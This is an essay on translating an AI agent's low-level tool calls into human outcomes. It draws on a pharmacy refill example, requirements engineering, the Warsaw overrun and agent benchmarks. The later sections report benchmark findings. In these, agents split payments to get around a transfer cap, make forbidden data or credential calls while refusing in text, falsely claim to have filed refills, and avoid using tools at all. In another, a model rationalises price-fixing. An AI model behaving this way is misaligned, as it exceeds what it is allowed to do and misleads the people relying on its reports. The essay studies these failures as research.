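# Translating an AI agent's actions into the outcomes people value

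## Tool calls, records and outcomes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that writes text in reply to text, can also operate other software. It can look up an order, change an address or pay a bill. The people it works for mostly care about the results of these operations, such as having their medicine or keeping their flat. A translation is a rule for what a given set of operations amounts to in human terms. In older software, the programmer worked out the translation in advance and built it into the screens and buttons. An agent chooses its operations as it goes, so the agent, or whoever checks it, needs the translation too.

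### What an agent can touch

Developers argued for years about what "agent" means. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions before settling on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) A tool is a function that a programmer has described to the model, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a request, for instance to look up a customer's orders. The surrounding program, known as the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes another request or a reply to the user. The loop runs until a stopping condition is met.

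Agents can use tools to act on many kinds of systems. AI SDK's developer documentation, *Agents*, lists reading files, calling APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another) and writing to databases. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) adds starting transactions and exporting documents. Some agents also control a web browser, so they can use anything with a web form. From here on, a low-level action means any single operation of this kind, such as a function call, a change to a record or a signed transaction.

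*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a well-known test of customer-service agents, simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot see the database directly. It can only call fifteen tools, seven of which change data. Each order has a status, and shop policy allows an exchange only if the status is "delivered". There are no real parcels, so a water bottle is just an entry with a price and a colour, and the "delivered" status only determines which functions the agent may use. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it means that an agent can get everything right without anything happening outside the database.

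### A refill marked as delivered

Now suppose a real pharmacy uses an agent to handle refills and home delivery. A patient with diabetes takes long-acting metformin and has tablets for four more days. She asks for a refill. The agent files the request, a pharmacist fills the bottle, a courier takes the parcel, and at some point the agent calls a function that sets the order's status to "delivered". Four different things are in play:

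| Level | In the example | Who is in a position to check |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The agent calls `update_order` with the status "delivered" | Anyone with the agent's log |
| Record | The order's status in the database is "delivered" | Anyone who can query the database |
| Event | The courier hands the parcel to the patient | The courier and the patient |
| Outcome | The patient has the right medicine before her tablets run out | The patient in part, her doctor in part |

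Some records are meant to cause an event, while others report one that has already happened. The difference is easy to miss because the agent may write both kinds with the same function. A refill request should lead someone at the pharmacy to fill a bottle. A "delivered" status reports that a parcel has arrived, and setting it does not move the parcel.

Health software already makes some of these distinctions. FHIR is a widely used standard for exchanging health records, and the draft page for FHIR's *Resource MedicationDispense* distinguishes the order for a medicine, the supply of it, the patient taking it, and a later report that she took it. A record of supply must have a status, a medicine and a patient or group, but the time of handover and the person who received the medicine are optional. The medicine field covers what "was (or was intended to be) supplied". So a valid record can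 have the status "completed" and still lack the time and the recipient, the two facts that would let anyone check the event.

Each step between the levels can fail, and most of the documented failures involve no AI at all.

**From call to record.** Sometimes an agent claims to have acted without calling a tool. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as healthcare agents with simulated patients. The weakest model often told patients that it had submitted a refill when no tool had run, while the strongest never did. More often, perhaps, a call changes one record but not another. When a doctor stops a drug, the clinic's record changes at once, but the pharmacy keeps a separate one. *CancelRx case study* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medicines that the clinic had stopped. At the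 clinics in the case study itself, medical assistants received a message to phone the pharmacy about each stopped drug. Most did not phone every time, and they used their own judgement to mark some messages as done.

Clinics now cancel many prescriptions by sending the pharmacy an electronic message called CancelRx. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (2022) cites two studies in which these messages succeeded 92.4% and 93% of the time. One medical assistant told Watterson and colleagues that a cancellation can fail because the patient has moved the prescription to another pharmacy, which the clinic has no way to see.

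**From record to event.** *Encino Branch, Encino, CA* (2025), an audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, examined delivery scans at a Los Angeles-area post office. On the morning of August 12, 2025, before the carriers arrived, auditors looked up the tracking histories of all 27 packages at the carriers' workstations. Nineteen already had a "Delivered" scan. Employees had scanned each of the nineteen as held at the customer's request and, seconds later, as delivered. Local managers attributed the practice to an instruction from higher management but could not produce it. The audit also found 425 packages with improper "Delivered" scans made at the office between April and June.

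The postal service treats "Delivered" as one of several scans that stop the clock on its commitment to deliver a package, and at the Encino branch "Delivered" seems to have come to mean roughly that the clock had stopped. Carriers at other branches also scan packages at the office. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) counted about 1.1 million clock-stopping scans that carriers made at their own delivery offices in February 2025. The count includes "No Access" and other scans as well as "Delivered", so it does not measure false deliveries.

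A parcel can also reach the right address with the wrong item inside. The measured rate of such mistakes at pharmacies depends heavily on the counting method. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of 62 studies that put dispensing errors at 1.6% worldwide, with individual studies ranging from 0 to 33%. The biggest source of this variation was the denominator, because some studies divided errors by patients and others by doses or items. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (2025) adds that researchers also define errors differently, so anyone measuring whether a pharmacy supplied the right medicine must first define what that means.

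**From event to outcome.** A patient can end up worse off even when the pharmacy fills the prescription as written. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* (Lohtaja, Schoultz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 461 prescribing errors that Finnish pharmacists had reported. In one, a doctor renewed a metformin prescription for the short-acting tablet instead of the long-acting one, and the patient suffered nausea. In another, an unclear medication list led to a triple dose of digoxin, a heart drug. If the patient in the running example got the short-acting tablets, the agent's log, the order's status and the courier's account could all still be correct.

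One of the invented patients in PatientAgentBench has kidney disease, takes a blood-pressure drug, and has an active ibuprofen prescription with one refill left. Taking both drugs is dangerous for someone with his condition. The refill tool checks that the drug is on the patient's list, the prescription is active, refills remain and a pharmacy is on file. If he has a pharmacy on file, an agent's request for more ibuprofen would pass every check.

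### Ontology, latent variable, utility function, translation

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or program uses to model the world. The pharmacy agent's ontology has orders, statuses, drug names, refill counts and dates, while the patient's has tablets, mealtimes and feeling sick. The two only partly overlap. In PatientAgentBench, the refill tool finds a drug by matching part of its name, subtracts one from the refills remaining and updates the date of the last fill. In the agent's ontology, a refill consists only of these steps. A partial match on "metformin" would fit both the short-acting and long-acting forms, which can affect the patient's stomach quite differently.

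A latent variable is a quantity that a model of the world includes but nobody observes directly, so it has to be inferred. Whether a patient is taking her medicine is an example. The Danish study *Perception of ADHD and Compliance in Relation to ADHD Medication* (2026) used the national prescription register to classify patients, and counted a gap of twelve months between redeemed prescriptions as stopping. Of the 435 patients classed as having stopped, 136 (31.3%) said in a questionnaire that they were currently taking ADHD medication. Of the 615 classed as continuing, 96 (15.6%) said they were not. Some people may have restarted or stopped between the two measurements, and some may have misreported. The researchers relied on the register, which they call the objective data, but it records only purchases, and the questionnaire records only what patients said, so neither measures pill-taking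 directly.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. With illustrative numbers, the refill might score 1 if the right tablets arrive in time, 0.6 if they arrive two days late, and less than zero if the wrong tablets arrive and the patient takes them. τ-bench similarly gives a score of 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct database and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. But it scores a database and some text, whereas the patient's utility function scores states of her life. Yao and colleagues note that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could get one after processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

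A translation is a rule or function that determines which human categories a sequence of low-level actions falls under, and to what degree. It needs the context as an input, because the same refill call can help one patient and harm another. The degree also matters, but records often omit it. Under FHIR, a pharmacy that supplies 40 of 100 prescribed tablets adds 1 to the fill number, the same as if it had supplied all 100.

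Written rules already exist for some small translations. One rule in a mapping guide for the US Veterans Health Administration, which converts older pharmacy records into FHIR ones, sets a refill's status to "completed" if a certain field has a value and "in-progress" if it is empty. The rule is clear enough for a computer to apply, but it only translates one record into another. A rule that established what the patient did with the medicine at home would need facts that neither record contains.

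### Two neighbouring problems

An ideal assistant would choose the actions *a* that maximize *U*(*T*(*a*, *c*)), where *c* is the context, *T* is the translation and *U* is the utility function. Since it is rarely certain of the context, it would usually maximize the average value of this expression instead. A real assistant can go wrong in three separate ways.

The agent may have the wrong *U*, meaning that it doesn't know what the person wants. The patient might prefer to collect her tablets, or she may have decided with her doctor to stop metformin. PatientAgentBench includes this difficulty by hiding each patient's story from the agent, which has to ask. The translation problem is a failure in *T*, and it can occur even when everybody agrees on what is wanted. In the running example they do agree, but one can still fail to get from a status field to a patient with her medicine.

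The agent may also have both right and still do something else. Cartagena and Teixeira cite ODCV-Bench, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to hit performance targets, where models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases. A better translation would not obviously help in those cases. However, the models made these judgements in a separate evaluation pass, so the evidence is a little weaker than it sounds. They may not have recognised the actions as unethical while acting, and if so, part of the problem would still be in translation.

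With only a log, it can be hard to tell these apart. The employees at Encino could see that the packages were still in the building, so the problem there wasn't that they didn't know where the packages were. But a customer's agent reading the same tracking page would see "Delivered" and, unless it had some reason to know how that office used its scanners, would tell the customer that the package had come.

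Much of the difficulty in connecting a tool call to its outcome is that the relevant knowledge is scattered. When an agent orders tablets for a patient, the agent has its log, the courier knows which door he knocked on, and only the doctor may know that the tablets have to be long-acting. Software engineers distinguish the requirement, which is what should be true in the world, from the specification, which is what the machine must do at its boundary. The facts that connect the two are usually not in any database, so getting from the call to the outcome involves working out which facts are needed and who needs to know them.

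## Requirements, specifications and the assumptions that join them

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the difference between a requirement and a specification at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s. Their examples were lifts, turnstiles and telephone systems. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues, such as who controls an event and what a requirement means. Their account applies to AI agents with few changes.

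### How R follows from K and S

The account separates a machine, the computer and software to be built, from its environment, the part of the world that the machine is supposed to affect. Some events belong to both. When a lift controller switches on the motor, the event happens in both the controller and the motor. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls these shared phenomena, and they form the machine's boundary. When a passenger gives up and walks away, that event is in the environment only.

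The requirement, R, is a condition on the environment, and the specification, S, is a condition on the machine's boundary. Domain assumptions, K, connect the two by describing what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.

The work is complete when R follows from the other two:

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that one can deduce the right-hand side from the left. Other authors write E or D for K. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, uses the term "domain assumption" and takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper on the "four dark corners" of requirements engineering.

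Jackson insists that R must be deducible from K and S. It isn't enough for R to happen to be true whenever K and S are, because that could depend on a further fact that nobody wrote down. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. Otherwise any requirement would pass the test, because anything can be deduced from a contradiction.

In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there, but the controller cannot measure the car's position. It can only run the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the controller starts the motor, waits for the sensor to come on and stops the motor. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it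 rises another 8 inches and stops 0.25 inches short. The specification refers only to the motor and the sensor, because all the distances are in the domain assumptions, K.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give three tests for whether a statement can serve as a specification. It may mention only shared phenomena, constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where the number of entries must never exceed the number of payments. This requirement fails the first test because the machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, but not a visitor getting through. The machine also cannot make people pay, but it can lock the barrier. Given that visitors must push the barrier before they enter and cannot push it while it is locked, the machine can meet the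 requirement by locking the barrier, provided that it relocks it fast enough.

### The refill, line by line

The pharmacy agent can go through the same exercise. The patient has four days of tablets left, so one possible requirement is:

R. The patient has the long-acting metformin that her doctor intends for her before her present tablets run out.

A tempting specification would be to file the request and then mark the order as delivered once she has the parcel. The second half fails the first test, because the agent has no access to her front door. It needs some event that it can receive in place of the handover, such as a message from the courier's system:

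S. When the patient asks for a refill and the prescription on file is active with refills remaining, the agent immediately files a request for that prescription. It sets the order's status to "delivered" only after the courier's system reports a handover.

Getting from S to R takes at least six domain assumptions (the times are illustrative):

- K1. The prescription on file is for the medicine that the doctor intends.
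- K2. The refill tool picks out that prescription and no other.
- K3. A pharmacist fills each request within two days, with the medicine named on it.
- K4. A courier brings each filled order to the address on file within one more day.
- K5. The patient lives at that address and gets what arrives there.
- K6. She really does have four days of tablets left.

S and K2 imply that a request for the right prescription enters the pharmacy's queue on the first day. It then follows from K3 that the bottle is filled within two days, and from K4 that the parcel reaches the address within three. K5 establishes that she receives the parcel, K1 that it contains the right tablets, and K6 that it arrives with a day to spare. The deduction fails if any of these premises is missing.

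The half of S about the "delivered" status does no work in this deduction. It serves a different requirement, that anyone who reads "delivered" can rely on it, and that requirement needs an assumption of its own:

- K7. The courier's system reports a handover only if the patient has the parcel.

Several of the failures in the previous section came from false assumptions of this kind. The Finnish doctor's metformin renewal made K1 false, matching on part of a drug's name can make K2 false, and the early scans at Encino made the postal equivalent of K7 false. An agent could fully satisfy S in all three cases.

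*What are Requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) lists four things to check. For correctness, the program must satisfy the specification S, and S together with the domain properties K must give the requirements R. For completeness, the developers must have found all the important requirements and all the relevant domain properties. A benchmark that compares an agent's final database with the correct one addresses only whether the program satisfies S.

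K must also describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating. Jackson notes that human habits are notoriously hard to predict under these conditions. If patients come to rely on an agent for their refills, they may stop counting their tablets, which would make K6 less reliable.

### Reverse thrust and the Warsaw overrun

Jackson's best-known example concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing by directing the engines' thrust forwards. Reversing an engine in flight can bring an aircraft down, so a computer locks the reversers until the aircraft is on the ground. In Easterbrook's version, the requirement is that reverse thrust is enabled only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The computer cannot observe this directly, but it receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels. The specification and two domain assumptions form a chain:

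reverse thrust enabled ⇔ wheel pulses on ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ moving on the runway

The first link is S and the other two are K. Anderson (2001) teaches the same example and labels the domain properties "assumed by developers". The deduction runs from left to right. If reverse thrust is enabled, there are pulses, so the wheels are turning, so the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Easterbrook's requirement that reverse thrust be enabled "only when moving on the runway" holds even during aquaplaning, the usual objection, in which the tyres slide on a film of water and may not turn. The last link is then false from right to left, because the aircraft is moving on the runway without its wheels turning, but the requirement doesn't use that direction. If the reversers are locked, the aircraft satisfies the requirement trivially, since reverse thrust isn't enabled. It violates the converse requirement,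 that the pilots can use reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, write the requirement with "if and only if", which covers both directions, and link the example to Lufthansa flight 2904.

Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, describes a braking logic that differs from the one in the lectures:

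| System | Condition for use on landing |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | Wheel speed on both main landing gears above a threshold that the brake computer works out |

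Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. Wheel speed could release the spoilers but not the reversers.

The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the pilots had moved the reverser levers to full, but they could not override the lock. The spoilers were fully extended two seconds after the left gear touched down, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

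The first assumption to fail was roughly that an aircraft is on the runway if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed. The crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed after a windshear warning, and they banked right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched down first, and at that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight for both shock absorbers to compress.

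Van Lamsweerde writes that the accident "might have resulted" from a false belief that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. This seems only partly right. Aquaplaning did weaken the braking later in the landing, but the reversers stayed locked because of the left shock absorber. The investigators identified the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well over the limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators also wrote that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operations manual affected the crew's actions.

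Even so, the real case supports Jackson's point fairly well. According to the report, the lock worked as designed, yet the pilots had no reverse thrust when they wanted it. If one compressed shock absorber had been enough to unlock the reversers, they would have been available up to nine seconds earlier, but an aircraft bouncing on one wheel could also have reversed its engines in the air. As long as the computer has only these signals, making it less likely to block reverse thrust on the ground tends to make it more likely to allow reverse thrust in the air.

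It is also unclear whether the aircraft had "landed" during those nine seconds. The crew thought that both gears were down, while the investigators called the first contact "casual" and dated the full touchdown from when the left gear touched the runway. Jackson warns that everyday terms are often ambiguous in this way. The term "flight" seems necessary for an airline's software, but people can disagree about whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. He recommends choosing a small set of terms that people can apply reliably and defining the rest from them, as one can define "aunt" from "male", "female" and "parent".

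### Causal links and counts-as rules

Some of the assumptions in the refill example are causal, such as that a parcel arrives because a courier drove it there. K7 depends instead on what the courier company treats as a handover. Suppose the company's system reports a handover when somebody signs on the driver's screen, because under its terms a signature counts as receipt. Signing does not cause receipt in the way that driving causes the parcel to move.

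The philosopher John Searle calls rules of this kind constitutive rules and gives them the general form "X counts as Y in context C". They make a new kind of act possible, as the rules of chess make it possible to checkmate an opponent. Regulative rules, such as a speed limit, instead govern something that people could do anyway.

*A dynamic logic of institutional actions* combines this with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's older distinction between two ways of doing one thing "by" doing another. The link can be causal, as when Jack kills Joe by shooting him, or conventional, as when a player wins at chess by checkmating her opponent. The conventional link amounts to Searle's counts-as. An AI agent's actions usually involve both. It orders tablets by filing a request, which is a conventional link, and it files the request by calling a function, which is a causal one.

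The role of the person acting matters for counts-as rules but not for causal links. In Herzig and colleagues' example, certain gestures at a Catholic wedding count as marrying the couple only if the person making them is acting as a priest. Similarly, the courier's terms might allow anyone at the address to sign, or only the patient. Whether an agent's request counts as an order could depend on whose account it uses.

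A causal link fails when the expected event doesn't happen, for example because the van breaks down. A counts-as rule can fail in a similar way, if the wrong person signs and the signature is invalid. But the rule can also work and still leave the patient without her tablets. If a neighbour signs and the courier's terms allow it, the order counts as received even if the patient doesn't have it. In that case the rule holds, and the false assumption is a separate one, that any order that counts as received has reached the patient. This assumption is easy to miss when people use "received" to mean both.

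Herzig and colleagues' logic has links from physical acts to other physical acts, from physical acts to institutional ones, and from institutional acts to other institutional ones, but none from an institutional act back to a physical one. In the refill example, the agent's request counts as an order, but that status alone can't fill a bottle. A pharmacist has to see a line on a screen, take it for a valid order and fill the bottle.

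K3 is therefore partly an assumption about how people respond to the record. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions about what people or other components should do. He separates them from domain properties, which follow from natural laws or physical constraints, and from hypotheses, which only tend to be true, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Someone may need to act to make an expectation hold, for instance by writing a procedure for staff to follow.

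Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned counts-as rules into a formal logic. They write something like A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s", meaning that A is enough for the institution to bring about B. Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, explain why the ordinary "if … then" of logic won't do. From "if A then B" one can infer "if A then B or C" for any C whatsoever. If a registrar's declaration counts as marrying two people, it would then also count as guaranteeing that either they are married or Nixon is impeached, which Jones and Sergot call bizarre. Their conditional blocks this inference. It does still imply a constraint within the institution, which one can write as:

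(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

Here Dₛ marks what the institution's rules require. So if a signature counts as receipt, then under the courier's rules, there cannot be a signature without receipt. The formula does not rule this out in the world outside the institution, where there may well be a signature but no parcel.

Sileno and colleagues argue that a logical conditional suits only some counts-as rules. It works well for rules that look like definitions, such as "bikes count as vehicles". Other rules involve a change. When someone raises a hand at an auction, this creates a bid, and a timeless conditional does not express that change.

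A causal link expresses change, but it does not seem right either, because a cause and its effect are separate events. Something can come between them, as when a thief takes a parcel from the doorstep. Nothing can come between the raised hand and the bid, because they are two descriptions of the same event. Sileno and colleagues instead propose supervenience, a relation in which the higher-level facts cannot differ unless some lower-level facts differ too.

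This is plausible as philosophy but less useful to a programmer. Supervenience implies that the bid depends on lower-level facts but does not identify them, so software will probably keep using conditionals that include as much of the context as someone thought to write in. The difference between the two kinds of link still matters for checking, because one checks a causal link by looking for its effect, such as a parcel at the address, and a counts-as rule by looking at the act itself, including who performed it, in what role and under which rules.

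Sileno and colleagues describe two refinements that seem useful for agents. Alexander Boer points out that people can perform an institutional act without meaning to, as thieves do not intend to qualify as thieves. Likewise, an agent that ticks a box on a checkout page might commit the patient to a monthly subscription, even if its ontology has no concept of a subscription. Frank Hindriks adds that a counts-as rule has no practical role until another rule attaches consequences to the new status. Knowing that a signature counts as receipt helps little unless the agent also knows that receipt ends the courier's liability or starts the period for returns.

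### Why a list of permitted operations does not secure the outcome

Put together, this gives an argument that the gap between an agent's operations and the outcomes people want is a specification problem:

1. An agent controls only events at its boundary.
2. What people value is mostly outcomes away from that boundary.
3. The assumptions joining the two are many, depend on context and are sometimes false.
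4. Therefore, no finished list of permitted operations guarantees the outcome.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it is weaker than it sounds. The turnstile controls entry to the zoo without controlling any visitor, because a locked barrier reliably stops people. Developers can also move the boundary. Easterbrook, for example, suggests adding sensors to a lift to detect people waiting. Similarly, a pharmacy agent that can phone the patient has a wider boundary than one that can only write to a database. But the agent still receives only her answer, and it has to assume that she has looked inside the bag.

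Premise 2 has exceptions. Someone who asks an agent to rename a file probably wants exactly that, so the requirement lies on the boundary. Other people want a change of status, such as the end of a subscription, which may require only the right message from the right account. The gap between the agent's action and the outcome is small in these cases, but it is larger for medicine or for a repair that has to stop a leak.

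The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Jackson holds that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, because there is no end to the considerations that might be relevant. But his lift works on a handful of assumptions, because engineers built the shaft, the motor and the sensors to make those assumptions true. A pharmacy could do something similar with a locker that opens only with the patient's code and reports each opening. So the premise need not hold everywhere. It seems strongest where an agent works in surroundings that nobody designed for it, for instance when it fills in forms on other companies' websites.

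One reason an agent can fail to meet a requirement is that it can't observe what the requirement depends on. Jackson considers an unusual extra requirement for the lift, that it should cancel a passenger's request if she gets out before reaching the floor she requested. No controller can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because it receives the same signals whether she gets out or somebody else does.

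Let *o*(*c*) be everything the agent can observe in context *c*. A specification can only tie actions to observations, so if *o*(*c*₁) = *o*(*c*₂), it must permit the same actions in both contexts. If no action is acceptable in both, no specification can guarantee that the requirement is met, however long it is. Suppose two patients have identical records for short-acting metformin, but one patient's doctor meant to prescribe it and the other's chose it by mistake. Any rule about whether to file the refill will be wrong for one of them. To handle both correctly, the agent must take an action that changes what it can observe, such as asking the doctor's office, and this only works if someone there knows and answers.

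The second route is more ordinary. A list doesn't help if nobody thought to include the difference between two situations, even if the agent could tell them apart.

"Guarantees" is a strong word, because the assumptions may sometimes be false. If each of the six assumptions in the refill example were true 98% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be true about 89% of the time. The patient might still get her tablets in some of the remaining cases, and for many purposes that success rate would be fine. Van Lamsweerde mentions requirements that a condition hold in at least some percentage of cases, but says that they make the arguments much more complicated and that engineers have little support for handling them. The probability also depends on K, so the list of operations alone is not enough to calculate it.

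The problem is partly ignorance about the world, since an agent that knew every relevant fact could work out a suitable action each time. But the facts are scattered among several people, and in most organisations nobody has written down which ones the agent is relying on. This makes it hard to tell, when an order goes wrong, whether the agent broke a rule or followed one whose assumptions were no longer true.

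### Asking for the outcome, or writing a longer list

One response is to skip the specification and give the agent the requirement itself, such as "make sure she has the right tablets before Friday". The agent then has to work out its own specification for each request, using whatever it knows about pharmacies and couriers.

Giving a system the requirement has an advantage over giving it only the specification, as van Lamsweerde's running example helps show. A car releases its handbrake automatically when the motor speeds up. This design assumes that the motor speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press it when they want to leave. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so on a hot day the brake could release when nobody wants to leave. A controller with only the specification would release it, while a system with the requirement and information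 about the air conditioner's effect might not.

The main drawback is that the derivation is no longer written down, so nobody else can easily check it. Someone also has to decide how far out to set the requirement. Jackson and Zave ask whether their zoo's requirement is about a turnstile, admitting visitors or profit. If it is profit, the developers might recommend selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. The same question applies to the refill. The requirement could be that the patient has her tablets, that she takes them or that her diabetes stays under control. Each step outwards brings the requirement closer to what she cares about but adds assumptions, some about things nobody observes directly.

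Some outcomes are also beyond any machine's control. The zoo wants visitors to be able to enter once they have paid, but a police cordon could stop them, or they could change their minds. Jackson and Zave settle for requiring that the machine not prevent them from entering. The equivalent for the pharmacy agent would be that it never prevents the patient from getting her medicine, which is achievable but much less than she asked for.

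The other response is to keep the list of operations and make it long enough. This works well when the requirement is about the boundary. If the pharmacy never wants the agent to spend more than £50 on a courier, a limit in the payment tool is enough. For requirements further from the boundary, van Lamsweerde describes obstacle analysis, in which designers suppose that each assumption is false and look for conditions that would make it so. They continue until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. In the handbrake example, this identifies the air conditioner, and the designers can then add an exception or give the driver a button. For K5, it would identify patients who have moved or are in hospital, and the agent could confirm the address before each delivery.

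Such additions are worth making, but some assumptions remain. In another of Easterbrook's examples, only authorised staff may use a database, so the system asks for an authorised password. This meets the requirement as long as nobody shares a password, which further rules about what the system does at login will not ensure.

Formal definitions can also hide a missing case. In the turnstile example, an "Enter" event occurs when a visitor pushes the barrier all the way. Someone who climbs over the barrier has not entered in this sense, so the count of entries stays below the count of coins and the formal requirement is still satisfied.

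A very long list is also hard to check. Jackson (2006) argues that a specification for traffic lights at a junction would be impossible to understand or check if it were written only in terms of the machine's signals. He would structure it around the requirement and refer explicitly to the properties of the road and its users, such as lines of sight and how drivers behave. For the pharmacy agent, this would mean keeping R and the seven assumptions next to the rule about filing requests. Then, if a patient mentions that she is staying with her sister this week, the agent or a member of staff might notice that K5 is false.

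## How well current agents judge what their actions amount to

If a patient mentions that she is staying with her sister, an agent needs only everyday knowledge to see that her parcel may go to the wrong place. Language models have plenty of this knowledge because they learn from human writing, so a programmer doesn't have to define consent, a leak or a delivery for them. This is the strongest reason to think the translation problem is fading, since lack of everyday knowledge was the main reason older software needed hand-written rules.

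The argument seems right about what models have learned. But in 2026, researchers found in several settings that a model can recognize a category in conversation and still fail to apply it while operating tools.

### The same request with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests and rules twice, once as chatbots and once as agents that could make transfers at a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade "structuring", which means splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. In one example, the chatbot declined to move $2,000 because of the cap, while the agent sent two transfers of $1,000. Each transfer was within the cap, but together they amounted to structuring.

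As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. As an agent, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B followed the rules on plain requests but broke them on 76% of the reworded ones. Both models were old by 2026. The comparison also makes the chatbot look slightly better than it should, because it can't move money anyway and loses nothing by declining.

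Anthropic reports a similar mismatch in a much newer model. During a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

Agents usually receive descriptions of their tools in JSON, a structured format with nested fields and type declarations. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this format itself makes agents less likely to refuse harmful requests, an explanation that has little to do with how well they judge outcomes. Given the same harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

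To find out why, Pan and colleagues took a pattern in the model's internal activations that earlier research had linked to refusal, and measured how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The score was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the agent, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text with the same meaning, the agent's score rose to 0.885. When they kept the JSON format but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, it rose only to 0.776. So most of the loss came from the format rather than from what the tools did. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat this format as a cue to act because they see it in training mainly when they are supposed to act.

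Their remedy is to have the model judge each request with plain-text tool descriptions before it sees the structured ones. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. The activation measurements come from three small open models, so the mechanism may be different in larger ones. If it is the same, some of the gap between talking and acting arises because the format of the input stops the model from refusing requests it can recognise as harmful, rather than from a failure of translation.

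### Refusing after making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP benchmark counts cases in which a model refuses in text but also makes a forbidden tool call in the same conversation. In one scenario, a model said it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had used forbidden arguments when calling tools to query clinical data and export a document.

One study tested six models from early 2026 in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 conversations with a clean refusal but had already made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. When the system prompt told the models to check authorisation first, the rates fell to between 1% and 31%, but 219 cases remained across the six models.

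Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, which is a little misleading. They scored only the final message, which came after all the tool calls. A model could have queried the records, seen patients' names in the results, and then declined to pass them on. That is still a failure, because the query was forbidden, but the model would have recognised the problem too late rather than contradicted itself. Of the 219 remaining cases, 167 involved exactly one forbidden call, which the researchers think makes exploration an unlikely explanation. We would also expect a single call if the first result alerted the model.

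With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of conversations, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Claude's lead came mostly from using no tools at all, which it did in 74% of conversations. Among conversations with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A pharmacy could not use an agent that did not use its tools for ordinary refills.

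Claude often identified the problem before it failed. A rough keyword classifier found this in 222 of Claude's 254 failures. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, resolved to follow proper security practice, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. It reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, which would determine whether the user had permission. This is a domain assumption, like the assumptions about couriers and addresses. In that run the assumption was true, and the controls blocked the calls. In other runs Cartagena and Teixeira had switched the controls off, and a model could not tell which kind of run it was in until a call failed.

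### Three incidents

Three incidents from 2026 show agents going wrong outside benchmarks, each because of a false assumption about the context.

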